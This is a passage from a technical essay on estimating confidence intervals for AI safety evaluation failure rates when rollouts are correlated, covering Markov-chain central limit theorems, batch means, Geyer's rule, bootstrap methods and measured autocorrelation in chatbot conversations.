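| Gordin and Lifšic, 1981 | sum of $\lVert P^kf\rVert^2$ | normal | $s>1/2$ |
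| Maxwell and Woodroofe, 2000 | sum of $n^{-3/2}\lVert V_nf\rVert$ | none | $s>1/2$ |

An evaluator who is unsure whether the chain is reversible therefore loses almost nothing by relying on Maxwell and Woodroofe.

### Conditions that are easier to use

If the chain has finitely many states and can reach every state from every other, Poisson's equation has a solution for every score. This holds even if the chain moves in a fixed cycle, because constants are the only functions that $P$ leaves unchanged, and a centred score has mean zero under the stationary distribution.

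For infinite chains, the usual conditions limit how long the starting state can matter. Roberts and Rosenthal measure its effect by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They show that this distance is also the largest difference between the two distributions' means for any quantity between 0 and 1. So if the state distribution after $k$ rollouts is within 0.01 of equilibrium, the predicted failure rate is within one percentage point of the long-run rate.

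Jones calls a chain polynomially ergodic of order $m$ if its distance from equilibrium after $k$ steps is at most $M(x)\,k^{-m}$, where $M(x)$ depends on the starting state $x$. For bounded scores, the central limit theorem holds if $m > 1$ and $M$ has a finite mean in equilibrium. This follows from Gordin's theorem, because the mean absolute prediction is then at most a constant times $k^{-m}$, and these terms have a finite sum exactly when $m > 1$. Unbounded scores need stronger assumptions. The central limit theorem can fail for scores with finite variance even when the chain approaches equilibrium geometrically. Keeping scores between 0 and 1 therefore lets an evaluator rely on the weaker conditions for bounded scores.

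A related condition is strong mixing, which means that events in the run become nearly independent as the number of steps between them grows. The strong mixing coefficient $\alpha(k)$ is the largest gap between the probability that two events at least $k$ steps apart both happen and the product of their separate probabilities. The central limit theorem holds for bounded stationary scores if the sum of the $\alpha(k)$ is finite. Jones notes that a function of the chain mixes at least as fast as the chain, so a safety score can satisfy this condition even if the agent's full state does not.

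The chain has the fastest kind of convergence if, from every state, it has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of jumping to a new state drawn from one fixed distribution. Its distance from equilibrium after $k$ steps is then at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. If an agent's whole state has a 1% chance of being wiped after each rollout, this condition holds with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and the bound is about 0.05 after 300 rollouts. The wipes also change the quantity being estimated, which becomes the failure rate of an agent with occasional wipes.

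### Three meanings of "stationary"

A stationary run starts in equilibrium and follows a fixed transition rule. Writers often assume ergodicity as well, but the three properties play different roles in the central limit theorem.

Starting in equilibrium is the least important condition. Jones works with Harris ergodic chains, which have an equilibrium distribution, don't move in a fixed cycle, and from any start are certain to reach every set of states that has positive probability in equilibrium. If the central limit theorem holds for one starting distribution of such a chain, it holds for all of them. The start still biases the average of a finite run, as the clean memory did earlier, and $h$ gives the size of this effect. For the memory chain, the expected total excess after a clean start levels off at $20 \times (-0.03) = -0.6$ failures, so the bias of the average shrinks like $1/n$,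 faster than the standard error.

The proof requires a fixed transition rule because it uses the same $P$ and the same $h$ for every rollout. The rule can include randomness in the test itself, such as drawing each task at random from the same pool. The test can also follow a repeating schedule, because the state can include the position in the schedule. No theorem in this section covers a run in which the model version changes halfway through.

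Ergodicity can fail even if the other two properties hold, as in the coin-toss example. It is the hardest of the three to check because a single run covers only the part of the state space it enters. If half of all agents get permanently stuck in an unsafe configuration and the evaluator observes only one agent that didn't, the evaluator can't detect the problem from that agent's scores.

### Do language model rollouts qualify?

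An evaluator usually sees the scores but not the full state, and can then use the history of scores as the state. This works because any stationary process can be treated as a Markov chain whose state is its entire past, a construction that Volný describes. If Maxwell and Woodroofe's condition holds for the agent's full state, it also holds for the score history, since predictions based on less information vary less. The 1981 theorem is of little use for this chain, because its state contains its own past, which again gives $PP^*=I$.

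*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) starts by treating a simple language model as a Markov chain. The model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) based on a fixed number of preceding tokens, called the context, which is the chain's state. If the model can eventually get from any context to any other and doesn't cycle through them with a fixed period, the frequencies of contexts in one long text converge to a unique equilibrium.

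Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, apply the same idea to modern language models. With a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and a context window of $K$ tokens, the chain has about $T^K$ states. They prove that it has a unique equilibrium and that after $n$ tokens the transition probabilities are within

$$(1-2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K\rfloor - 1}$$

of it, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability of moving between any two full contexts in $K$ steps.

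This bound has no practical value for a real model. The probabilities of moving from one context to all the others add up to 1, so the smallest can't exceed one divided by the number of contexts. GPT-3 has more than $10^{9600}$ contexts, so the bound stays close to 1 until the model has written more than $10^{9600}$ tokens. Convergence can be slow even in tiny models. Zekri and colleagues trained a model with a two-token vocabulary and a context window of three tokens. At a sampling temperature of 1, it reached equilibrium in about 300 steps. At 0.2, where the model nearly always picks the most likely token, it still hadn't after a million.

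The theorems above, however, require only that the past's effect on predictions of future scores fade, so the full context doesn't have to mix. An agent that adds every action to a log never returns to an earlier state, so its full state has no equilibrium, but its failures may still depend only on the last few entries. We can't tell from the size of the context window whether they do, because that depends on the agent and the score.

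The equilibrium may also not be unique, because the proof assumes that every token has a positive probability. This is false if the system always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) or discards unlikely ones. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) asked four models to rephrase a sentence and then to rephrase the result, for 50 rounds. Under greedy decoding, the runs typically ended in one fixed sentence or a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "begin" and "start" in an otherwise unchanged sentence. With random sampling, the models kept producing new sentences for much longer.

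Geng and colleagues conclude that runs are not guaranteed to all end up in the same set of states. An agent that settled into different habits depending on its first task would be non-ergodic, as in the coin-toss example. Geng and colleagues also alternated between prompts, which makes the transition rule change from round to round. Adding the current prompt to the state restores a fixed rule.

*Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests for reversibility, which would make $P$ normal. It uses 50,228 recorded moves by an agent that proposes mathematical formulas, each based on the previous one. In a reversible chain, each state can be assigned a potential so that the difference between two states' potentials determines the ratio of forward to backward transition probabilities between them. The measured log-ratios had a correlation of 0.92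 with the differences in the fitted potential. This is fairly strong evidence that the agent is approximately reversible, but the 1981 theorem requires $P$ to be exactly normal. Each state in this experiment was also a single formula, whereas an agent that accumulates notes has a memory that grows over time, which gives its states a direction in time.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) comes closest to a practical check. Its pipeline, TraceToChain, sorts the steps of an agent's rollouts into a few states, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, and estimates the transition probabilities between them. Each rollout ends in success or failure, so the chain describes steps within a rollout and treats separate rollouts as independent. The pipeline accepts the fitted chain only if it passes two tests. The first uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which weighs fit against the number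 of parameters, to check whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves predictions. The second, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the predicted and observed distributions of the number of steps to success.

In simulations, the pipeline accepted all 30 data sets that came from a true Markov chain and rejected all 15 in which the next state depended on the last two. The AIC test made all 15 rejections, and the test on times to success made none. On seven other synthetic corpora, the fitted chains predicted the share of held-out rollouts that had succeeded by each step to within 5.3 percentage points. All seven came from true Markov chains with added noise, so they show that the pipeline can recover such a chain but, as the paper states, they don't prove that real agent traces are Markov.

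Evaluators could apply the AIC test to a sequence of safety scores, but a pass would be weak evidence that only the latest score matters for predicting the next. In a large-sample calculation for 1,000 scores from the memory chain, the test has a nearly 50% chance of selecting the model that makes this assumption. That model justifies the lag-1 shortcut, which makes the interval for this chain far too narrow. The test has little power here because the second-latest score adds hardly any information by itself.

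### Rare long episodes

The central limit theorem can fail for scores of 0 and 1 even if the chain is ergodic and its transition rule never changes. Suppose that after each safe rollout an unsafe episode begins with probability 2%, and that an episode lasts at least $k$ rollouts with probability $k^{-1.5}$. These invented numbers give nearly the same failure rate (5%), average episode length (2.6 rollouts) and number of episodes (about 19 in 1,000 rollouts) as the earlier two-state example, but the rare long episodes are longer. In the two-state chain, an episode always has a 62% chance of continuing, whereas here an episode that has already lasted $j$ rollouts will last about $2j$ more on average. An agent might behave like this if it treats its own past actions as precedents.

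The autocovariances shrink like $1/\sqrt k$, so their sum is infinite. Poisson's equation still has a solution $h$, but $h$ grows in proportion to the age of the episode, and long episodes are common enough to make the mean of $h^2$ infinite. The norms $\lVert P^kf\rVert$ shrink like $k^{-1/4}$, which is too slow to satisfy the condition in any row of the table.

Maxwell and Woodroofe mention another approach. If a chain keeps returning to one particular state, the stretches between visits are independent, so the ordinary central limit theorem can be applied to them. That theorem fails here because each stretch is a safe spell plus an episode, and the length of an episode has infinite variance. The sum of $n$ scores then typically differs from its mean by an amount proportional to $n^{2/3}$, so the typical error of the average shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$. Halving that error takes eight times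 as many rollouts instead of the usual four. The standard deviation of the average shrinks even more slowly, like $n^{-1/4}$, because it is dominated by the few runs in which one episode takes up a large share of the rollouts.

The errors are also lopsided. About 11% of all failures occur in episodes of 100 rollouts or more, but such an episode begins only once in about 53,000 rollouts. Most runs of 1,000 rollouts contain none and give an average below 5%, while a run with one can give 15% or more. An evaluator who sees 19 short episodes learns almost nothing about the long ones, which determine the size of the error.

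If the chance of reaching length $k$ were $k^{-2.5}$, the variance of the episode length would be finite and the central limit theorem would hold. The mean of $h^2$ would still be infinite, so the 1978 condition would fail, but Maxwell and Woodroofe's would hold.

In a chain with finitely many states, the probability of an episode eventually falls geometrically with its length, so the central limit theorem holds in the limit. But a chain with as many states as a language model has possible contexts can follow the $k^{-1.5}$ pattern for far longer than any evaluation lasts, and over that range its errors behave like the infinite chain's.

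## How is the long-run variance estimated from one run?

In the examples so far, we knew the transition probabilities. A real evaluator has only the scores, and must estimate the long-run variance from the same run used to compute the average. Most methods for this come from econometrics and from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), in which statisticians compute averages over a complicated distribution by simulating a Markov chain whose equilibrium is that distribution. Each simulated step takes little compute, so MCMC runs often have 100,000 steps or more. An evaluation with 1,000 agent rollouts is very short by comparison.

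### Why adding up every autocovariance fails

The sample autocovariance at lag $k$ is

$$\hat\gamma_k = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n-k}(Y_i-\bar Y)(Y_{i+k}-\bar Y).$$

The obvious estimate of the long-run variance is $\hat\gamma_0$ plus twice all the others. But that total is the square of the summed deviations, divided by $n$:

$$\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\hat\gamma_k=\frac1n\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n (Y_i-\bar Y)\Big)^2=0.$$

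Deviations from an average always sum to zero, so the estimate is zero for every possible data set.

Stopping at an earlier lag avoids the exact cancellation, but the estimate can still be noisy. Geyer (1992) points out in *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo* that the sampling variance of $\hat\gamma_k$ levels off at about $\frac1n\sum_j\gamma_j^2$ as $k$ grows, where $j$ runs over all lags, positive and negative. Hundreds of long lags therefore each add about the same amount of noise, even though the true autocovariances at those lags are almost zero.

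In the two-state example with $r=0.6$ and 1,000 rollouts, the noise in an estimated long-lag autocorrelation has a standard deviation of 0.046. The true autocorrelation drops below that at lag 7, so stopping the sum there omits little. In the memory chain, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.033, and the true autocorrelation starts at only 0.072. It falls to the noise level at around lag 16, but later lags contribute 44% of the sum. The methods below differ mainly in how they limit the contribution of long lags.

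### Batch means

The evaluator cuts the run into $a$ consecutive batches of $b$ rollouts, so that $n=ab$, and averages each batch. If the batches are long enough, their averages $\bar Y_1,\dots,\bar Y_a$ are nearly independent, and their spread gives the variance directly:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{b}{a-1}\sum_{j=1}^{a}(\bar Y_j-\bar Y)^2 .$$

The interval is $\bar Y \pm t\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $t$ comes from Student's t distribution with $a-1$ degrees of freedom. With 20 batches, and so 19 degrees of freedom, $t$ is 2.09 instead of 1.96. The larger multiplier allows for the error in $\hat\sigma^2$. If the 20 batch averages are normally distributed, the standard deviation of $\hat\sigma^2$ is about a third of its value.

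Short batches make the estimate too small, because a batch average includes only the covariances between rollouts in the same batch. For the two-state chain, $b$ times the variance of a batch average is the exact finite-run formula with $b$ in place of $n$. As a multiple of the variance of one score, at $r=0.6$ this is

$$4-\frac{7.5\,(1-0.6^b)}{b}.$$

Batches of 5 therefore give a factor of about 2.6 instead of 4, and batches of 50 give about 3.85. The table gives the average estimate for 1,000 rollouts, which is very slightly lower because the estimator measures deviations from the run's own average.

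| Batch size | Number of batches | Two-state chain | Memory chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 2.61 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.25 | 1.55 |
| 20 | 50 | 3.62 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 20 | 3.84 | 2.76 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.92 | 3.25 |
| True factor for 1,000 rollouts | | 3.99 | 3.82 |

The two chains need almost the same correction, but batches of 50 are long enough for only one of them. If the averages were normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval from batches of 50 would contain the true average about 91% of the time for the memory chain. An evaluator can estimate the long-run variance at several batch sizes and see whether the estimate levels off. If it is still rising at the longest usable batches, the run is too short, or possibly the failure rate shifted partway through.

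Rare failures also make the batch averages far from normal, so the variance estimate is noisier than the t distribution allows for. In the two-state example, a batch of 50 contains 2.5 failures on average, usually in one or two bursts, and 35% of batches contain none.

Flegal and Jones (2010), in *Batch means and spectral variance estimators in Markov chain Monte Carlo*, quantify the choice of batch size. The bias is about $-2\sum_k k\gamma_k/b$, which shrinks as batches get longer, while the variance of the estimate is about $2b\sigma^4/n$, which grows. The mean squared error is smallest at

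$$b=\Big(\frac{(2\sum_k k\gamma_k)^2\,n}{\sigma^4}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

For 1,000 rollouts, this formula gives batches of about 15 for the two-state chain and 60 for the memory chain. With these batches, the variance estimates are still 12% and 24% too low on average. Mean squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, but underestimates make the confidence intervals too narrow and so lower their coverage. I would therefore use longer batches than the formula suggests.

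For bounded scores, $\hat\sigma^2$ converges to the true long-run variance if the chain approaches equilibrium geometrically and $b$ grows like $n$ raised to any power between 0 and 1. The run needn't start in equilibrium. With a fixed number of batches, the estimate never converges, but the t interval is still valid in the limit because it accounts for the remaining error. Geyer advises using no more than 10 to 30 batches.

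Li and Qin (2024) prove in *Multivariate strong invariance principle and uncertainty assessment for time in-homogeneous cyclic MCMC* that batch means remain consistent when the chain applies several transition rules in a fixed cycle, provided that all the rules have the same equilibrium. That is a strong requirement for an evaluation that rotates through task types. Making the batch length a multiple of the cycle length at least gives every batch the same mix of tasks.

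### Weighted autocovariances

Another approach is to add up the sample autocovariances with weights that fall to zero at a chosen lag $b$:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{b-1}w(k)\,\hat\gamma_k .$$

Time-series statisticians call these spectral variance estimators. The most common weights are Bartlett's, $w(k)=1-k/b$, which econometricians call the Newey–West method. Apart from small effects at the ends of the run, this estimator equals batch means computed from all $n-b+1$ overlapping batches of length $b$. It therefore has the same bias as ordinary batch means, and Flegal and Jones show that its variance is a third lower. They recommend the smoother Tukey–Hanning weights, $w(k)=\frac12(1+\cos(\pi k/b))$, with $b=\sqrt n$. Their consistency theorem for these weights requires $b$ to grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$, so it does not quite cover this choice.

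Flat-top weights reduce the bias by staying at 1 up to lag $b/2$ before falling. *Batch size selection for variance estimators in MCMC* (Liu, Vats and Flegal, 2018) shows that with overlapping batches this amounts to doubling the Bartlett estimate at $b$ and subtracting the one at $b/2$, which cancels the part of the bias proportional to $1/b$. At $b=50$, the expected factor for the memory chain rises from about 2.8 to 3.4. However, the variance of the estimate doubles, and the estimate can occasionally be negative. Liu and colleagues recommend flat-top weights for shorter runs, where they found these weights less sensitive to the choice of $b$.

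Automatic rules for choosing $b$ can fail when the correlation is weak but long-lasting. One rule that Liu and colleagues test finds the first lag after which five successive autocorrelations are all below $2\sqrt{\log(n)/n}$, and sets $b$ to twice that lag. With 1,000 rollouts the threshold is about 0.17, but the true autocorrelations of the memory chain never exceed 0.072, so the rule would usually make no correction.

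### Geyer's initial-sequence rule

Geyer's method lets the data decide where to stop. It adds up neighbouring autocovariances in pairs, $\Gamma_m=\gamma_{2m}+\gamma_{2m+1}$, so that

$$\sigma^2=-\gamma_0+2\sum_{m=0}^{\infty}\Gamma_m .$$

In a reversible chain, the autocovariances are a mixture of geometric sequences $\lambda^k$, with positive weights and every $\lambda$ between −1 and 1. A single $\lambda^k$ can be negative at odd lags, but the sum of an adjacent pair, $\lambda^{2m}+\lambda^{2m+1}=\lambda^{2m}(1+\lambda)$, is positive and decreases as $m$ increases. The true autocovariances must therefore have positive pair sums, so a negative estimate can only be noise. The evaluator adds up the estimated pair sums in order and stops before the first negative one. *Multivariate initial sequence estimators in Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2017) describes the result as the first local maximum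 of the running total.

The true pairs also decrease, so a refinement replaces any estimated pair that exceeds an earlier one with the smallest value so far. In Geyer's simulation of 10,000 steps with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.98, this greatly reduced the worst overestimates and hardly affected the underestimates.

Geyer's estimator doesn't require choosing a batch size. Geyer proved that for a reversible chain, the estimate doesn't fall below the true variance in the limit. Banerjee and Vats (2024), in *Efficient Multivariate Initial Sequence Estimators for MCMC*, say it is still an open question whether the estimate converges to the true variance. *Efficient shape-constrained inference for the autocovariance sequence from a reversible Markov chain* (2022) introduces a more recent estimator, which fits a whole autocovariance sequence of the shape that reversibility allows. Banerjee and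 Vats note that this estimator has been proved consistent but was slower in their simulations.

The guarantee against underestimation holds only as the number of rollouts goes to infinity. For the memory chain with 1,000 rollouts, a rough normal calculation suggests that the first negative pair appears at around lag 22 in a typical run. The true autocovariances up to that lag give a factor of only 2.9, while the full factor is 3.88.

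Without reversibility, the rule can stop too early. Suppose an agent is careful for three rollouts after each failure and then relapses for a long time. The true sum of the autocovariances at lags 2 and 3 may be negative, in which case the rule discards all the positive autocovariances that follow. Banerjee and Vats call reversibility a critical assumption for every estimator of this kind. Many MCMC algorithms are reversible by construction, but an agent that accumulates notes is not. Sample autocovariances can't show whether a process is reversible, because any stationary sequence has the same autocovariances forwards and backwards.

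The rule also works well with batch means. When the batches may be too short, the RDocumentation page for an R function that implements the rule recommends applying it to the batch averages and multiplying the result by the batch length. With batches of 5 in the two-state example, the covariances between batches add the missing 1.4.

### Fitted models

An evaluator who assumes that the score itself is a two-state chain only has to count transitions, with nothing to tune. The share of safe rollouts followed by a failure estimates $a$, the share of failures followed by a safe rollout estimates $b$ (here a probability again, not a batch size), and $\hat r=1-\hat a-\hat b$ gives the factor $(1+\hat r)/(1-\hat r)$. Even when the assumption holds, 50 failures give only a rough estimate of $r$. The standard error of $\hat r$ is about 0.07, and values one standard error either side of 0.6 give factors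 of 3.3 and 5.1. When the assumption is false, more data doesn't remove the resulting error. For the memory chain, the estimated factor converges to about 1.16.

The natural extension is an autoregressive model, which predicts each score as a weighted sum of the previous $m$ scores plus noise. If the weights are $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$ and the noise has variance $\sigma_e^2$, the long-run variance is

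$$\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma_e^2}{(1-\phi_1-\dots-\phi_m)^2}.$$

Liu and colleagues choose $m$ by AIC and use the fitted model to compute the best batch size. They prefer this to a lag-1 model because the quantities of interest, like the memory chain's scores, are usually not Markov chains. The R package coda uses the same formula directly to calculate effective sample sizes. When no finite $m$ is exactly right, the estimate is consistent only if $m$ grows with the length of the run. Adding one lag barely helps with the memory chain, raising the factor from 1.16 to 1.31, and as we saw earlier, AIC leaves out even that lag about half the time.

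### The moving-block bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates how much an average would vary by resampling the data. Resampling single rollouts would destroy their order, so the moving-block bootstrap resamples blocks of $b$ consecutive rollouts. The evaluator draws $n/b$ blocks at random with replacement from the $n-b+1$ overlapping blocks in the run, joins them into a new run and records its average. After several thousand repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these averages form the interval. If the data consist of many separate conversations, the evaluator can resample whole conversations instead.

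Apart from end effects, the variance of the resampled averages equals the overlapping-batch estimate divided by $n$. The bootstrap therefore still requires a choice of $b$, and blocks of 5 still recover a factor of only about 2.6 in the two-state example. For consistency, $b$ must again grow while $b/n$ shrinks to zero, and the run must mix fast enough. The bootstrap's advantage is that its interval needn't be symmetric. When the failure rate is low, the averages have a longer tail on the high side, and the percentile interval reflects this and can't extend below zero. But the interval includes no t correction, so it tends to be too short when the run contains only a few blocks.

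### Coverage in published experiments

Flegal and Jones simulated a first-order autoregressive process with normal noise 2,000 times and counted how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean. Their results for batch means were:

| Batch size | Lag-1 correlation 0.5, $n$ = 1,000 | 0.95, $n$ = 1,000 | 0.95, $n$ = 10,000 | 0.95, $n$ = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n^{1/3}$ | 93.2% | 61.4% | 76.6% | 87.2% |
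| $n^{1/2}$ | 94.2% | 83.8% | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| $n^{2/3}$ | 94.8% | 92.7% | 93.3% | 94.7% |

Every batch size worked well with moderate correlation, but the $n^{1/3}$ rule did poorly when correlation was strong. Its coverage was poor at 1,000 steps, where its batches are about 10 long, and well short of 95% even at 100,000, where they are about 46 long. This was still much better than no correction, which would give about 25% coverage at that level of correlation. Bartlett weights with $b=n^{2/3}$ reached 87.2% coverage in the setting where batch means reached 92.7%. Much of that gap probably comes from the multiplier, because Flegal and Jones used 9 degrees of freedom for the ten batches but about 900 for the weighted estimator.

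Accurate confidence regions are harder to compute for many average scores jointly than for one. Banerjee and Vats simulated a 12-dimensional process 1,000 times, with correlations between successive steps of 0.89 to 0.99 depending on the direction, and computed 95% regions for all twelve means at once. After 5,000 steps, the regions contained the true means in 47% of simulations with batch means, 59% with weighted autocovariances and 65% with a multivariate form of Geyer's rule. Their own estimator takes each variance from Geyer's rule and the correlations from batch means, and its coverage was 72%. With 500,000 steps, all four methods had coverage between 95% and 98%.

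These processes have normally distributed scores, unlike a record of rare failures. The most relevant published test I know of, in *Fixed-Width Output Analysis for Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Jones, Haran and colleagues, 2005), estimates a probability of 0.044 from a chain of zeros and ones. In 2,000 replications, coverage was 92.0% with batches of length $\sqrt n$, 86.9% with batches of length $n^{1/3}$, and 87.4% with 30 batches. The runs averaged between 46,000 and 58,000 steps, so coverage is likely to be worse for a safety evaluation with a similar failure rate and 1,000 rollouts. Jones and colleagues point out that the simple interval performs poorly for small probabilities even when the data are independent.

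Another method, regenerative simulation, cuts the run whenever the chain returns to one fixed state, so the pieces are exactly independent. Its coverage in this example was 89.4%. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a batch size, but must be able to recognise when the agent's entire state has restarted.

### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

The figures from Jones and colleagues come from runs whose length wasn't fixed in advance. Under a fixed-width rule, the evaluator keeps adding rollouts until

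$$t\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the desired half-width (0.005 in the example above), and never stops before a minimum number $n^*$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the coverage of this procedure approaches the stated level if $\hat\sigma^2$ converges to $\sigma^2$ with probability 1 and a slightly stronger form of the central limit theorem holds. With a fixed number of batches the first condition fails.

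At any realistic $\varepsilon$, the rule tends to stop when the variance estimate happens to be low. Flegal and Jones tested it on a simulation for a medical regression with three coefficients, using $\varepsilon=0.3$ and a minimum of 5,000 steps. With batches of length $n^{1/3}$, the simulation stopped after 6,400 steps on average and coverage was about 70%. With batches of length $\sqrt n$, it stopped after 18,500 steps on average and coverage was about 92%. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 raised coverage to 85% for the $n^{1/3}$ batches but didn't change it for the $\sqrt n$ batches.

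The minimum length is especially important when failures are rare. A run with no failures has $\hat\sigma=0$, so it satisfies any width target. In the two-state example, where the true failure rate is 5%, about 13% of runs have no failures in the first 100 rollouts, compared with 0.6% if rollouts were independent. With $n^*=100$, an evaluator would stop each of these failure-free runs and report a failure rate of zero with a zero-width interval.

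### Runs that are too short

When a run is only a few correlation times long, all these estimators tend to understate the variance, because they measure deviations from the run's own average. If the agent spends most of the run in one condition, the run's average moves towards the average for that condition, and the deviations show only the variation within it. On average, each $\hat\gamma_k$ is too low by roughly $\sigma^2/n$, and in a short run this is a large share of the total.

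Suppose the note in the memory chain appears with probability 0.05% after each rollout and disappears with probability 0.2%, both one twentieth of their earlier values. The agent still has the note one fifth of the time and still fails in 5% of rollouts in the long run. But the memory's correlation time is now 400 rollouts, so a run of 1,000 is only two and a half correlation times long. The true variance factor for such a run is 39, and the standard error is 4.3 percentage points.

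Batches of 50 give an average estimate of 2.7. This is nearly the same as the estimate for the original memory chain, where the true value is 3.8. The longest possible batches, the two halves of the run, give 15 on average. No weighting can fix this, because about half of these runs never contain the note. An evaluator with one of those runs sees a steady failure rate of 2% and no sign of correlation. Geyer advises treating a run that doesn't look stationary as too short, but that check misses many of the runs here that are too short, because they look stationary.

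### Intervals without a central limit theorem

The multiplier 1.96 also requires a roughly normal average. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *MCMC Confidence Intervals and Biases*, drop that requirement by using Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance. The probability that a quantity is at least $d$ away from its mean is at most its variance divided by $d^2$. If $n\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)\le B^2$ and the chain starts in equilibrium, setting this probability to 5% gives the interval

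$$\bar Y\pm\frac{B}{\sqrt{0.05\,n}}\approx\bar Y\pm4.47\,\frac{B}{\sqrt n}.$$

This interval has at least 95% coverage at every run length and doesn't require reversibility or a central limit theorem. For other starting states, Jiang and colleagues prove that a slightly larger multiplier, such as 4.48, is enough as the run length grows to infinity. For a fixed run length, the evaluator can add a bound on the bias to the half-width. For the memory chain, this would add only 0.06 percentage points after 1,000 rollouts from a clean start.

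The interval is 2.3 times as wide as the normal one. In the two-state example, where $B^2=0.19$, it is 5% plus or minus 6.2 points instead of 2.7, which is too wide to be useful unless the run is much longer. The interval is valid for the processes from the previous section whose variance settles down but whose average never becomes normal. For the agent with rare long episodes, it isn't valid in the limit, because $n\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)$ grows without bound, so no single $B$ works for every $n$.

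Finding $B$ is harder. Jiang and colleagues ran 100 or 1,000 independent copies of each chain and chose a round number above the variances they observed. In one example, $n\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)$ was between 2.6 and 4.3 at various run lengths, and they set $B^2=5$. An evaluator with a single run has to take $B$ from the estimators above, all of which can be far too low. Chebyshev's inequality applies whatever the shape of the distribution, but its coverage guarantee may not hold if $B$ is too low.

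### When no failures occur

If every score is zero, all the sample autocovariances are zero, and every estimator in this section returns a variance of zero. One failure in 1,000 rollouts hardly helps, because batch means then give a variance factor of 1 for any batch size, as if the rollouts were independent.

As we saw earlier, any upper limit on the failure rate then depends on an assumption about how failures cluster. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate $p$ at which a run without failures would have a probability of exactly 5%. For independent rollouts,

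$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n ,$$

which is 0.3% for 1,000 rollouts.

In the two-state chain, the first rollout is safe with probability $1-p$, and each later one, following a safe rollout, is safe with probability $1-a$. Since $p=a/(a+b)$ and $r=1-a-b$, we have $a=p(1-r)$. The probability of no failures is therefore

$$(1-p)\big(1-p(1-r)\big)^{n-1}\approx e^{-n(1-r)p}$$

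when $p$ is small and $n$ is large. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n(1-r)} .$$

With $n=1000$ and $r=0.6$, the limit is 0.75%. The earlier calculation with Crow and Miles's formula gave 0.78% because it fixed the probability of a repeat failure at 62% instead of fixing $r$ at 0.6.

Putting the effective sample size (250 here) into the $3/n$ rule would wrongly give 1.2%. That size reflects the varying lengths of the bursts as well as their number, but the lengths do not affect the chance of seeing no bursts.

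The run does limit how often bursts begin, to about 3 in 1,000 rollouts. To turn this into a failure rate, the evaluator has to assume an average burst length, perhaps based on a related behaviour that occurs more often. An average of 2.5 rollouts gives the 0.75% above. If bursts lasted 20 rollouts on average, 1,000 rollouts without a failure would be compatible with a long-run failure rate of 5.5%.

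## How much dependence has been measured, and what do clusters and restarts fix?

The examples so far use invented correlations. Few researchers have published measured correlations for language models, and the most detailed set comes from conversations. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) analysed 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four chatbots (ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude). The conversations contain 11,639 turn pairs, each made up of a user's message and the model's reply. Schessl computed 66 metrics for each pair, measured each metric's correlation between neighbouring pairs within a conversation, and averaged the results over conversations.

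In the April 2026 version of the paper, these lag-1 autocorrelations, averaged within families of similar metrics, range from 0.057 to 0.928. The lowest is for the distance between the embeddings of successive turns (an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning). The highest is for running totals, which are correlated because each total includes all the earlier values. The autocorrelation of a per-turn safety score probably lies in between. Schessl predicts 0.3 to 0.6 for Llama Guard, a classifier that rates single messages, but did not measure it. If the correlation decays geometrically, those values multiply the variance of an average by 1.9 to 4.

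Schessl then tested which metrics were associated with three labels, one of which marks manipulative replies. Ordinary tests, which treat all turns as independent, gave 81 significant associations. Of these, 34 (42%) failed a stricter procedure, which required significance both with a reduced effective sample size and in a bootstrap of whole conversations. Schessl also looked for associations in 152 of the conversations and checked whether they replicated in the other 50. Of the 44 associations that passed the stricter procedure, 25 (57%) replicated, compared with 9 of the 30 (30%) that passed only the ordinary test.

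Schessl surveyed about 30 papers from 2020 to 2025 that report turn-level statistics for conversations with language models. Four modelled the dependence between turns in some way, and the other 26 made no correction for it.

### Does the 42% hold up?

Schessl's effective sample size is the lag-1 shortcut, $n(1-r)/(1+r)$, which applies to an average. The variance of a correlation between two series depends on the autocorrelation of both. If the series are unrelated, the products of their deviations at times $k$ steps apart have a correlation equal to the product of the two autocorrelations at lag $k$. With geometric decay at rates $r_1$ and $r_2$, the effective size is therefore

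$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-r_1r_2}{1+r_1r_2}.$$

*The effective number of spatial degrees of freedom of a time-varying field* (Bretherton et al., 1999) gives this formula for correlations, which it traces to Bartlett in 1935, and the shortcut for averages.

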